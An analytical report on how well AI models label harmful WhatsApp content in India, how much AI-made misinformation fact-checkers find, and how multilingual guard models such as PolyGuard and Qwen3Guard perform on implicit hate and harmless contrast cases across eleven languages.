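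Nemani and Garimella also matched the messages to headlines from five prime-time television presenters. They found 2,884 messages on 45 news topics, and 62% of these were images or videos. On average, 28% of the messages on each topic were viral. They compared this with 1% in the whole collection. But if they searched only the analysed set, the fair comparison is with the roughly 20% of messages in that set that were viral, which would make televised stories only somewhat more likely to be viral than other content.

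### What the local annotators agreed on

Nemani and Garimella first collected human labels to test the AI labels against. They recruited 40 annotators from the places where the donors lived, and at least three of them reviewed each of 16,379 messages. The annotators saw each message in its original chat and could scroll through the surrounding conversation. The researchers treated the majority's choice as the correct answer. The labels covered topics and harms but not whether an item was AI-generated.

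The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. For most labels it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of messages as hateful and alpha is 0.4. They disagree on 5.7% of messages, compared with 9.5% by chance, but when one marks a message as hateful, the other agrees only 43% of the time.

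Labellers often agree less on tone and harm than on topic, even in English. For *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), two people labelled comments, mostly in English. Their agreement was "substantial" on the type of content but only "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) on sentiment and toxicity.

Some of the disagreement in Uttar Pradesh was about what counts as harm. Nemani and Garimella noticed that annotators sometimes treated a message as ordinary when the researchers considered it clearly hateful or false. If a model flags such a message, the test counts it as a false alarm, even though the researchers would consider the flag correct. Local annotators recognise coded phrases that outsiders miss, but they may have grown used to hostility.

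### How the models scored

As of October 2025, Nemani and Garimella used four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled the texts, and Google's Gemma3-27B labelled the images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process a video's sound as well as its pictures, labelled the viral videos. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B labelled the other videos from one low-resolution frame per second, because Gemini was too expensive to run on them. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

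The table shows F1 scores, first with the natural mix of messages and then after the researchers added artificial examples of the rarer class to rebalance the training data.

| Label | F1 before rebalancing | F1 after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Religious | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Hateful | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Health advice | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Misleading claim | 0.26 | 0.54 |
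| Anti-Muslim | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Caste-related | 0.16 | 0.33 |

An F1 of 0.60 could mean that a system misses four in ten hateful messages and that four in ten of its flags are wrong. The paper gives only F1, so we don't know the actual balance between misses and false alarms, or the false-positive rate on ordinary conversation.

F1 depends on how common a label is, so scores for different labels are hard to compare. The data contained 2.2 non-political messages for every political one, so a program that labeled every message political would score 0.48. For caste the ratio was 55 to 1, and a program that labeled every message as about caste would score less than 0.04. Part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.16 is therefore due to how rare caste messages were.

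It is also unclear how far the models fell short of a person, because Nemani and Garimella don't report how well a single annotator matched the majority vote. In the earlier example with an alpha of 0.4, one annotator scored against the other would get an F1 of 0.43, though a majority vote is more stable than one person's opinion. The annotators also had an advantage because they saw the surrounding chat, while each prompt to the models covered a single text, image or video.

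Some of the outputs printed in the paper's appendix are clearly wrong. One message promises free phone credit from the billionaire Mukesh Ambani to anyone who follows a link. It looks like a scam, but the text model filed it under commerce and did not mark it as misleading. Another message complains about the quotas that reserve college places for disadvantaged castes, and asks readers to save the country from "reservation termites". The prompt defined any explicit or implicit reference to caste as caste-related, but the model labeled this message as not caste-related. The errors also included false alarms, such as when the model that handled ordinary videos marked footage of someone gently holding a small bird as misleading.

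When the privacy software anonymised the complaint about quotas, it also replaced sums of money, such as college fees, so the stored text no longer matched what the group had read. Blurring is a bigger problem for tests of deepfake detectors, which cannot look for signs of a face swap in a blurred face.

After rebalancing, text had the lowest score on all eight labels. For hateful content, F1 was 0.37 on text, 0.58 on videos and 0.70 on images. The text model was also the smallest of the four, so these results do not show that text is harder to judge.

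Nemani and Garimella tried to improve the labelling with a program that automatically rewrites prompts and checks them against labelled examples, about 5,000 for each task. The results barely changed, and some got slightly worse. They conclude that the wording of the prompts was not the main limit on performance, and blame the rarity of harmful messages, weak cues and disagreement over the labels. That may be right, but the same small text model both rewrote the prompts and answered them. A more capable model might have gained more from clearer instructions.

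### An unexplained training step

The rebalanced scores are hard to interpret because Nemani and Garimella contradict themselves about how they used the labels. In their methods section, they write that they used the labelled messages only for evaluation, not to train models. But in their results, they describe "baseline classifiers" and others trained with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class.

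SMOTE represents each message as a list of numbers. It takes a rare example *x* and a similar rare example *y*, then creates a new one somewhere between them:

new example = *x* + λ(*y* − *x*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

These additions make harmful examples more frequent in a classifier's training data, so it flags messages more readily. This cannot work on a model that only receives a prompt, so some classifier must have been trained on labelled data. The appendix contains prompts, sample outputs and charts, but it does not identify the type of classifier, its numerical inputs, or which messages were used for training and which for testing.

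The improvement is real if the researchers set the test messages aside first and rebalanced only the training data. If they rebalanced everything first, the test set would contain artificial blends of messages from the training data, which are easier to classify. There is some evidence against this, because five of the eight rebalanced scores are below 0.67, the score for flagging every message in a test set that was half positive.

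Duplicate messages may also have inflated the scores. The same forward can appear in dozens of groups, and a classifier trained on one copy can reproduce its label for another copy in the test set. Nemani and Garimella don't mention removing duplicates or keeping all copies of a message in either the training or the test data. Until they publish these details, the scores after rebalancing are best treated as an upper estimate. Even at those scores, most of the harm labels would be too unreliable for automatic moderation, as Nemani and Garimella conclude.

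### Viral and ordinary messages as test material

Most labels were easier to get right on viral messages than on ordinary ones.

| Label | Viral, before | Ordinary, before | Viral, after | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hateful | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Misleading claim | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Health advice | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
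| Caste-related | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

("Before" and "after" refer to rebalancing.)

Nemani and Garimella suggest that widely forwarded items are more explicit and fit familiar categories better. That is plausible, although the pattern was reversed for news. A difference in the share of harmful items between viral and ordinary messages could produce much the same gap. For example, a classifier that catches 60% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have an F1 of 0.67 on viral messages if 20% of them were hateful, but 0.37 on ordinary messages if 3% were.

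The two sets also differ in format. Videos made up 52% of the labelled viral messages but 6% of the ordinary ones. Gemini, which handled the viral videos, was the only model that could process audio. Text, where the scores were lowest, made up 56% of the ordinary set. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of virality.

Whatever the cause, a score from viral content overstates how well a system would do in everyday chats. The overall scores have the same bias, because viral messages were 23% of the labelled set but only 1% of the donations. For hateful content, the ordinary-message scores of 0.11 and 0.33 are a better estimate of performance in a typical group than the overall scores of 0.29 and 0.60.

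Researchers nevertheless tend to collect viral content because of privacy concerns. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* that collecting only messages that have already reached a wide audience is less intrusive. They used WhatsApp Explorer to collect viral messages in three countries, and people who knew the local context labelled them.

| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
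|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 men from one village | 74 university students | 75 people from a list of research volunteers |
| Groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Misinformation | 26% | 30.5% | 10.5% |
| Hate speech | 19.6% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| False items already fact-checked | 60 of 158 | 17 of 53 | 20 of 64 |

The large difference in hate speech would matter to anyone building a test, since a random sample of viral messages from Colombia would contain almost none. However, the groups of donors were small and very different. All the Indian donors were Hindu, although their village has a Muslim minority. Garimella and colleagues stress that the percentages describe only viral messages. If viral messages were 1% of what the Indian donors received, as in Uttar Pradesh, about one in 400 of all the messages they received would be viral misinformation. The share of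 false messages in the other 99% is unknown.

Fact-checkers had already checked 97 of the 275 false items across the three countries, or 35%. Software that recognises only known rumours, like the kind tiplines use, would have missed most of the others. Group members seldom corrected false messages themselves, and Garimella and colleagues found just two cases.

Garimella has since released 7,495 anonymised viral messages from the same three countries. He left out the ordinary messages because WhatsApp chats are private, so a developer cannot use the collection to measure how often a classifier flags everyday conversation.

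## How much AI-made content has been found

The Uttar Pradesh labels did not cover AI generation, so they cannot show how much AI-made content the donors received. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella looked for such content in an earlier, smaller set of donated messages and found very little. Most other counts come from fact-checking organisations, whose recent percentages are many times higher. This is probably partly because AI-made content has increased, but the organisations also count different things.

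### Viral WhatsApp messages in 2023

About 400 people from three villages in central and northern India donated messages from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. The donations contained over a million items, but Garimella examined only the 2,000 or so that carried the "forwarded many times" label between August and October 2023. Annotators inspected these by eye and identified fewer than a dozen (less than 0.6%) as AI-made.

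Several of these items were deceptive. People passed off AI-made pictures as photos of a new railway station in Ayodhya, and another picture seemed to show Israeli troops moving through Gaza. In one video, a Hindu monk with AI-animated lips made hateful remarks about Muslims. But the items also included heroic pictures of gods, an erotic video and an inspirational clip, so the number of harmful items was even smaller.

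Garimella reports no AI-written text, but this is weak evidence that there was none. He writes in one place that the annotation covered text, images, audio and video, but says in his limitations section that it covered only images and videos. He also acknowledges that AI-written text is hard to recognise.

Garimella argues that anything that spread widely should appear among the viral messages. That is reasonable for a faked railway station, but a cloned voice asking one person for money would never be labelled viral. He concedes that his method misses messages tailored to individuals or small groups. He thought these were still uncommon in rural India in early 2024, though he had no data on them.

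The figure was much the same during India's general election that spring. "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated," Garimella told the Thomson Reuters Foundation for *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Both figures date from a time when image and voice generators were weaker than they are now and handled Indian languages badly.

### Fact-checks from 2024 to 2026

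The Shakti Collective, a project of more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms, checked claims about the same election. Of the content they checked, 86% was images or video but only 2% was AI-generated, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024). The Forum attributes the low figure to the cost of sophisticated deepfakes and to tools that worked mainly in English and Hindi. It expected deepfakes to reach regional languages as costs fell.

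The Indian site Boom found a higher share in 2024, when 8.35% of its fact-checks were AI-related. In 2025 the share rose to 20.5% (219 of 1,067). Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, counted 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The share grew faster than the count because Boom published less. The 2024 figures imply about 1,290 fact-checks in total, and if Boom had published that many in 2025, the AI-related share would have been 17%.

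Individual events also raised Boom's count. It included 45 fact-checks of deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of which appeared after India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025. Another 78 covered "AI slop", low-quality content made to attract clicks, such as pictures of the footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) covers fact-checks by the British charity Full Fact. AI was a confirmed or suspected factor in 24% of its fact-checks from January 2025 to March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Most of these cases were suspicions. Of the 112 items in the study, Full Fact had stated without reservation that AI was involved in 33 and called it almost certain in another 13. If those 112 items make up the 24%, Full Fact published about 470 fact-checks in the period, and the 33 unreserved verdicts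 would be 7% of them.

The newest regular figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network of fact-checkers covers the European Union and Norway. EDMO (2025) reported that 205 of 1,486 fact-checks in November 2025 (14%) concerned AI-made content, a record at the time. EDMO (2026) reported a new record for the following month, with 252 of 1,605 (16%). The share was 15% in June 2026, four points higher than in May, and *FIFA World Cup 2026* (EDMO, 2026) links the rise to a trend for AI-made videos of football fans. The share fell in August and returned to 15% in September, with 235 of 1,525, according to *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (EDMO, 2026).

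| What was counted | Period | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Viral messages in donated Indian WhatsApp groups | August–October 2023 | Under 0.6% |
| Shakti Collective's election fact-checks | April–June 2024 | 2% |
| Boom's fact-checks | 2024 | 8.35% |
| Boom's fact-checks | 2025 | 20.5% |
| British fact-checks, including suspected AI | January 2025–March 2026 | 24% |
| Fact-checks in the EU and Norway | September 2026 | 15% |

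The fortyfold difference across the first five rows, which span about two years, is almost no evidence of growth because it compares Indian WhatsApp groups with British fact-checks. The choice of what to check can make a large difference even within one country and one year. The two Indian fact-checking figures for 2024 differ by a factor of four. The Shakti Collective checked election claims for three months, while Boom checked claims of every kind all year.

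### What the percentages are shares of

The percentage of viral messages that are AI-made describes the content people forwarded most. Of these measures, it is the closest to what circulates in closed groups, but viral messages were only about 0.2% of the items in Garimella's collection.

The percentage of tips that turn out to be AI-made reflects what people doubted, and it depends heavily on what the tipline asks for. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit asks the public only for audio and video they suspect are AI-made. It had received hundreds of files by the end of the 2024 election, according to ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*. The share of AI-made files among them would mostly measure how often senders guessed correctly. A general tipline might receive many copies of an obvious fake, such as a picture of a politician with six fingers, and never receive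 a convincing one.

Fact-checkers also select which claims to investigate and publish. The Indian government's unit, PIB Fact Check, received 275,638 queries between April 2020 and July 2026 and set aside 71% of them because they did not concern the national government. A cloned voice in a family chat would normally be excluded for the same reason. Full Fact considers a claim's reach, its possible harm and whether checking it would teach readers about a technique of deception. It also drops some investigations that end inconclusively, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out. These criteria make Full Fact more likely to cover AI-made items while they are new, but less likely to publish checks of fakes that are hard to prove.

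Fact-checkers also find most of their material on platforms they can observe. Dawn (2026) reported that the Pakistani project iVerify identified X as a main driver of disinformation, while WhatsApp remained "largely unobservable". This finding partly reflects the difference in access.

On an open platform, researchers can collect posts directly, without relying on editors. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that about 12% of images but only 1% of texts in election posts on X were AI-generated. Some of that gap may exist because AI-written text is harder to identify. Even so, applying one percentage to a whole chat could mislead, because a group that shares mostly pictures could have a very different amount of AI-made content from one that shares mostly typed messages.

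### How a fact-check share can double while circulation stays flat

Suppose 10,000 false items circulate each year and 500 of them (5%) are AI-made. A fact-checking organisation has enough staff to publish 1,000 fact-checks a year. In the second year, its editors become more interested in AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items in circulation | 500 | 500 |
| Other false items in circulation | 9,500 | 9,500 |
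| Fact-checks of AI-made items | 100 | 200 |
| Fact-checks of other items | 900 | 800 |
| AI share in circulation | 5% | 5% |
| AI share of fact-checks | 10% | 20% |

If *f* is the share in circulation and editors are *k* times as likely to choose an AI-made item as any other, then

share of fact-checks = *kf* ÷ (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

In the example, *k* rises from about 2.1 to 4.75 while *f* stays the same. Nobody knows *k* for Boom or Full Fact, so *f* can't be calculated from their percentages. By the same arithmetic, a steady share can hide growth. EDMO's share has stayed near 15% since late 2025, apart from some dips, but the amount of AI-made content in circulation could have doubled over that time if editors had grown tired of checking it.

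Raw counts have a different weakness, because they grow as more material is collected. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), a rough worldwide compilation, reports that AI-involved claims rose 249% between two periods in early 2026. But the total number of claims it compiled also rose, from 504 to 1,613, so the AI share rose only from about 31% to 33%.

Changing editorial taste is still unlikely to explain the whole increase since 2024. Boom's count doubled in a year. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that the number of its articles with suspected AI involvement rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, though Full Fact warns that this was not a rigorous count. EDMO's network set records in the same period. These organisations have different editors and audiences, and image and video generators were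 becoming better and cheaper. More AI-made falsehoods probably circulated in 2025 than in 2024, but the fact-checks cannot show how many more, especially in closed groups.

### AI-made items that nobody recognises

A count made by eye includes only the fakes that someone recognised. If false alarms are rare,

share found = true share × share of fakes recognised

Fact-checkers still depend heavily on visible mistakes. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that glitches, such as malformed hands, were part of the evidence in 68 of the 112 cases, and that such glitches are becoming less common. Fact-checkers can often expose a fake video of a politician by finding the genuine footage behind it. They can't do this with audio alone, and the voice may belong to a skilled human impersonator.

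Ordinary people recognise even less AI-made content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one experiment in which participants mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and another in which listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. Many such fakes would therefore never reach a fact-checker.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's procedure could also miss AI-made content. During the 2024 election, the unit asked outside experts for an analysis only if at least three detection tools indicated AI, and its staff found that background noise or music made AI speech harder for the tools to identify. The unit received more real videos with AI-made soundtracks than full deepfakes, and an annotator looking for odd hands would miss an AI-made soundtrack.

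The 2023 WhatsApp figure is therefore a lower bound, but probably not a badly misleading one for images and video. If the annotators had recognised only one in five AI-made items, the true number would have been about 55 of the 2,000 viral messages, still under 3%. The correction would be much larger today because more content is AI-made and less of it has visible flaws.

Better detection can also make AI-made content seem to be increasing. Google now adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to images and videos from its AI tools and has given some fact-checkers software that detects it. OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026. Fact-checkers can now prove AI involvement in pictures they might once have abandoned as inconclusive, which raises the count even if the number of such pictures stays the same.

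Some counts may be too high. Full Fact's 24% includes items that AI may not have made. Automatic detectors can count far more items than people can, but false positives inflate their totals. The classifier in the earlier example had the same problem, flagging almost 6% of messages when only 1% were harmful.

### AI and organised campaigning

Garimella concludes that AI was not a major tool of electoral influence in India, and that the ability to distribute content matters more than the ability to make it. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had spent more than a decade building teams that write political messages and pass them through networks of WhatsApp groups. A party with such a network gains little from being able to make pictures more easily, and without a network, even a large number of pictures may not be forwarded. He also warns governments against using AI-made content as a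 reason to weaken encryption.

Older evidence shows that large-scale political deception did not need AI. The political scientist Gilles Verniers, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, notes that misinformation has long been part of political strategy in India. Shahi and Hale cite an estimate that up to 13% of images in large public WhatsApp groups during the 2019 Indian election were false or misleading, years before realistic image generators were widely available.

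However, a low count of AI-made items does not establish the rest of the argument. Garimella measured how often AI-made content went viral, but not who organised its distribution or whether it changed anyone's mind. His sample also did not include tailored messages, where he thinks AI could help most. He calls AI a "force multiplier" for existing campaigns and thinks it could give new parties an edge, so the two explanations are less opposed than they appear. The argument hardly applies to fraud, because a scammer with a cloned voice needs only one phone number and no distribution network.

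Repeated donations from the same kinds of groups could help settle the question for elections. Researchers would label which items were AI-made and which came from organised accounts, then compare how far each spread among messages on the same topic. If organised accounts reached large audiences with or without AI, and AI-made items from everyone else barely spread, Garimella would be right about distribution. If ordinary users' AI-made items spread as far as those from organised accounts, AI would be replacing some of the organisation that campaigns used to need. *Synthetic Politics* provides partial evidence of this kind for X, where 10% of the users who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of those images. That may reflect organised campaigning, but a few heavy users often dominate ordinary sharing too, so the figure should be compared with the pattern for images not made by AI.

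The number of people who see AI-made content does not by itself show how much it influences them. An experiment could show consenting participants the same false claim, either as an AI-made video or as a real photograph with a false caption, and compare what they believe a week later. Another test could compare languages. If a shortage of writers and voice actors used to limit campaigns in smaller languages, cheap AI should increase the volume of false content there more than in Hindi or English, where campaigners already had plenty of both.

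## Moderation classifiers and guard models in eleven languages

Most labelled examples of harm are in English, so developers need ways to extend moderation classifiers to languages with few or none. Guard models often combine the three main methods for doing this. These models do well on their developers' tests, but they did much worse on a harder test in eleven languages in October 2026, especially in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

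### How a classifier reaches a new language

Developers usually start from a model pretrained on unlabelled text in many languages, such as the popular XLM-R, which covers 100. This pretraining gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, whatever their language, much like the claim-matching models that tiplines use. If developers then train the model on English examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe", part of what it learns carries over to Hindi without labelled Hindi examples.

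The transfer is weakest for languages that were rare or missing in pretraining. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) tested AfriBERTa, a model whose pretraining data contained no Arabic script. On two North African Arabic dialects, it scored 12 and 31 points lower than a comparable model with broader pretraining. Transfer is also weaker for some languages that were in the pretraining data, because the model splits their words into many meaningless fragments.

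The second method is to translate English safety data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages to train a guard model of the same name. About 1.47 million were machine translations from an English collection, and each kept the label of its English original. The rest were real conversations between people and chatbots.

Translation can lose the detail that makes a message harmful. Kumar and colleagues asked speakers of each language to rate 50 translated items, and the average score was 81 out of 100. The majority verdict on whether an item was harmful was nearly always the same for the English and the translation. Individual speakers agreed with one another far less, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.48, so the labels were open to dispute. Translations of long texts were worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged one translation system's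 French translations of 1,725 chatbot answers and rated 481 entirely correct, 1,163 partly correct and 81 bad.

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in the English original, so a classifier can't learn from it an insult that exists only in Hausa. Translation software also performs worst in the languages with the least labelled data, which is why Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages. Any flaws in the translated data can spread to other guard models because developers reuse it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, takes its multilingual training data from PolyGuard's collection.

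Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, uses translation and relies heavily on pretraining. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that it covers 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages supply 94% of the 1.19 million training examples, and Chinese and English alone supply almost half. For most of the 119, the guard must depend largely on what the underlying model learned from ordinary text.

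The third method is to borrow from related languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) translated a set of prompts into 100 languages and used XLM-R to compute an average embedding for each language. An algorithm used these averages to sort the languages into eight clusters, one of which held Hindi, Kannada, Sindhi and other Indic languages. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and trained a classifier on about 30,000 labelled English examples and their translations into the other 12.

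The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 0.86 in English and between 0.83 and 0.86 in 11 low-resource languages for which it had no labelled data. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 0.84 on Assamese, almost as high as the 0.85 scored by a model trained on Assamese.

Whether the training and test languages need to be related is less clear. On Indic languages, training on Hindi gave a score of 0.86 and training on Chinese gave 0.83. On East and Southeast Asian languages, Chinese gave 0.86 and Hindi 0.85. Training on both beat training on either alone in both groups, so using a variety of training languages may matter as much as using related ones.

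All these scores come from machine-translated tests, which may be easier for a model that learned from machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of natively written material, the larger CREST scored only 0.57 and the smaller one 0.69. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the gap. The figure of 100 languages refers to XLM-R's pretraining, and the paper gives detailed scores for only a fraction of those languages.

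### The case for wide coverage

Guard models that cover many languages perform much better than earlier ones. PolyGuard reached an F1 of 0.87 at recognising harmful requests on Kumar and colleagues' own 17-language test, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta. The Qwen team compared several guards on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in dozens of languages. Qwen3Guard classifies content as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its strict mode flags controversial content, while its loose mode allows it.

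| Guard model | English F1 | Arabic F1 | Average F1 in 30 smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| PolyGuard | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

("8B" means that the model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

In strict mode, the larger Qwen3Guard does nearly as well in Arabic as in English, and its average score in the 30 other languages is far above Llama Guard 3's. Developers could hardly have built 30 separate classifiers this good, because the labelled data doesn't exist. Muhammad and colleagues found some independent support for sharing one model among languages. A single classifier trained on all 15 of the African languages they studied scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.76 for separate classifiers built on the same underlying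 model.

In the same table, switching from strict to loose mode widens the gap between English and Arabic from 4 points to 31. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test, but an operator has to choose a mode in advance. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from a rival developer, reports the same weakness in the larger Qwen3Guard, whose F1 in loose mode fell from 0.84 on PolyGuard's test to 0.52 on RTP-LX.

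Some developers also leave false alarms out of their tests. On eight further datasets, Kumar and colleagues measured only the share of unsafe items that each guard caught, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 54.1 million examples, and reports an average F1 of 0.85 on text. The operator writes each rule as a question, such as whether a message promotes violence, so a platform could add a rule for a local form of abuse. The model still applies the same threshold of 0.5 to everything.

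### A harder test in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether classifiers recognise what a message does or only react to its words. They used HateCheck, a public set of short English test sentences, and its counterparts in ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences.

From each language they took two groups of cases. The first had 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases, such as neutral mentions of a minority, swearing without malice, and counter-speech, which quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The second had 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. A classifier that relies on offensive words should flag much of the first group and miss much of the second.

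Sabadin and colleagues ran five freely available systems on these sentences: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R, a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. They counted only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts as flags, which corresponds to loose mode. Each cell below gives the share of harmless contrast cases flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed.

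| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

No system kept both error rates below 20% in any of the eleven languages. PolyGuard caught almost all the implicit hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless sentences. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted the small Qwen3Guard model's "controversial" verdicts as flags (strict mode), it flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten languages and 68% in romanised Hindi.

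These sentences are hard for people too, so the researchers compared the systems with the native speakers who had labelled the sentences for HateCheck's creators. They measured each person's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones let through. They measured the systems by AUC, except for the word list, which gives no scores, so they used balanced accuracy for it too. This comparison favours the systems measured by AUC, because AUC measures how well a system ranks the sentences overall, while a person makes one yes-or-no decision per sentence.

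In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system scored reliably below the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and three guard models in French, where the native speakers' own score was unusually low. French annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful, so the labels may be wrong or the sentences ambiguous.

### Why a new threshold cannot repair romanised Hindi

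If a guard misses 77.1% of implicit hate, lowering its threshold only for romanised Hindi would still leave it poor at separating hate from harmless cases. A lower threshold makes the guard flag more messages but doesn't change how it ranks them. All three guard models had an AUC of 0.54 on romanised Hindi, which means that a random piece of implicit hate outscored a random harmless case only 54% of the time.

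AUC puts a limit on what any threshold can achieve. Pair every hateful case with every harmless one. The share of pairs in which the hateful case lands above the threshold and the harmless one below it is the recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases let through. In all these pairs the hateful case has the higher score, so they all count towards AUC, and therefore

recall × (1 − false-positive rate) ≤ AUC

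With an AUC of 0.54, a guard that caught 90% of the hate would have to flag at least 40% of the harmless cases. Even that would require a peculiar ranking. If each lowering of the threshold brings diminishing returns, as it normally does, the limit is tighter:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

The right-hand side is 0.08 here, so catching 90% of the hate would mean flagging at least 82% of the harmless cases.

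In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 22.9% of the implicit hate and flagged 19.9% of the harmless cases. PolyGuard caught 60.0% and flagged 56.7%, so it caught more hate mostly because it flagged more of everything. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 91.4% of the implicit hate and flagged 26.2% of the harmless cases.

Only a better ranking would help, and the native speakers' balanced accuracy of 0.92 shows that one is possible. The toxicity classifier scored highest in romanised Hindi, at 0.64.

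### How one setting over-flags some languages and leaves others unprotected

The word list is the simplest example of how different errors can affect different speakers. Its makers translated it semi-automatically from an Italian list into more than 50 languages, with very uneven coverage. It flagged over half of the harmless cases in English, but few in Arabic, where it caught no implicit hate. The Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they matched nothing in romanised text.

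In languages where the list flagged more harmless cases, it tended to miss less hate (rank correlation −0.91 across the eleven languages). Adding words therefore catches more hate but also flags more harmless cases. When Sabadin and colleagues restored the very common words they had removed from the list, the share of harmless English cases flagged rose from 52.7% to 70.2%, and the share of hate missed fell from 60.7% to 45.7%. Much of the implicit hate that the list caught contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

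A fixed threshold can have the same effect without any word list. The toxicity classifier flagged everything that scored above 0.5, but its typical score for a harmless case was 0.83 in Portuguese and 0.03 in French. In Portuguese, it flagged 57.8% of harmless cases and missed 24.6% of the implicit hate, while in French it flagged 41.9% of harmless cases and missed 54.3% of the implicit hate. A separate threshold for each language could even out these differences, but it would not make the classifier good in either language, because its AUC was 0.62 in Portuguese and 0.53 in French.

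PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in any other language except romanised Hindi, so Arabic speakers would get little protection in return for the extra false alarms.

In romanised Hindi, judging the guard models by false alarms alone is as misleading as judging the word list that way. All three guards flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more implicit hate there than in any other language.

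### Why the gap grew with capability

The larger guard models were much better in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly any better in the other two. The table gives AUC.

| Guard model | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi | Best language minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

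The spread between languages grew because the highest scores rose and the lowest did not. Upgrading from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one could leave some users less protected. The large model flagged fewer harmless cases in all eleven languages, and in nine of them its ranking had improved enough that it also caught more hate. An average over all eleven would show only an improvement, but in Arabic the ranking barely improved, so as false alarms fell from 43.4% to 28.7%, the share of hate missed rose from 49.7% to 63.4%.

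Sabadin and colleagues do not establish why these two languages gained so little. Script is a plausible explanation for Hindi. PolyGuard's training data includes Hindi, but translation software normally outputs it in Devanagari.

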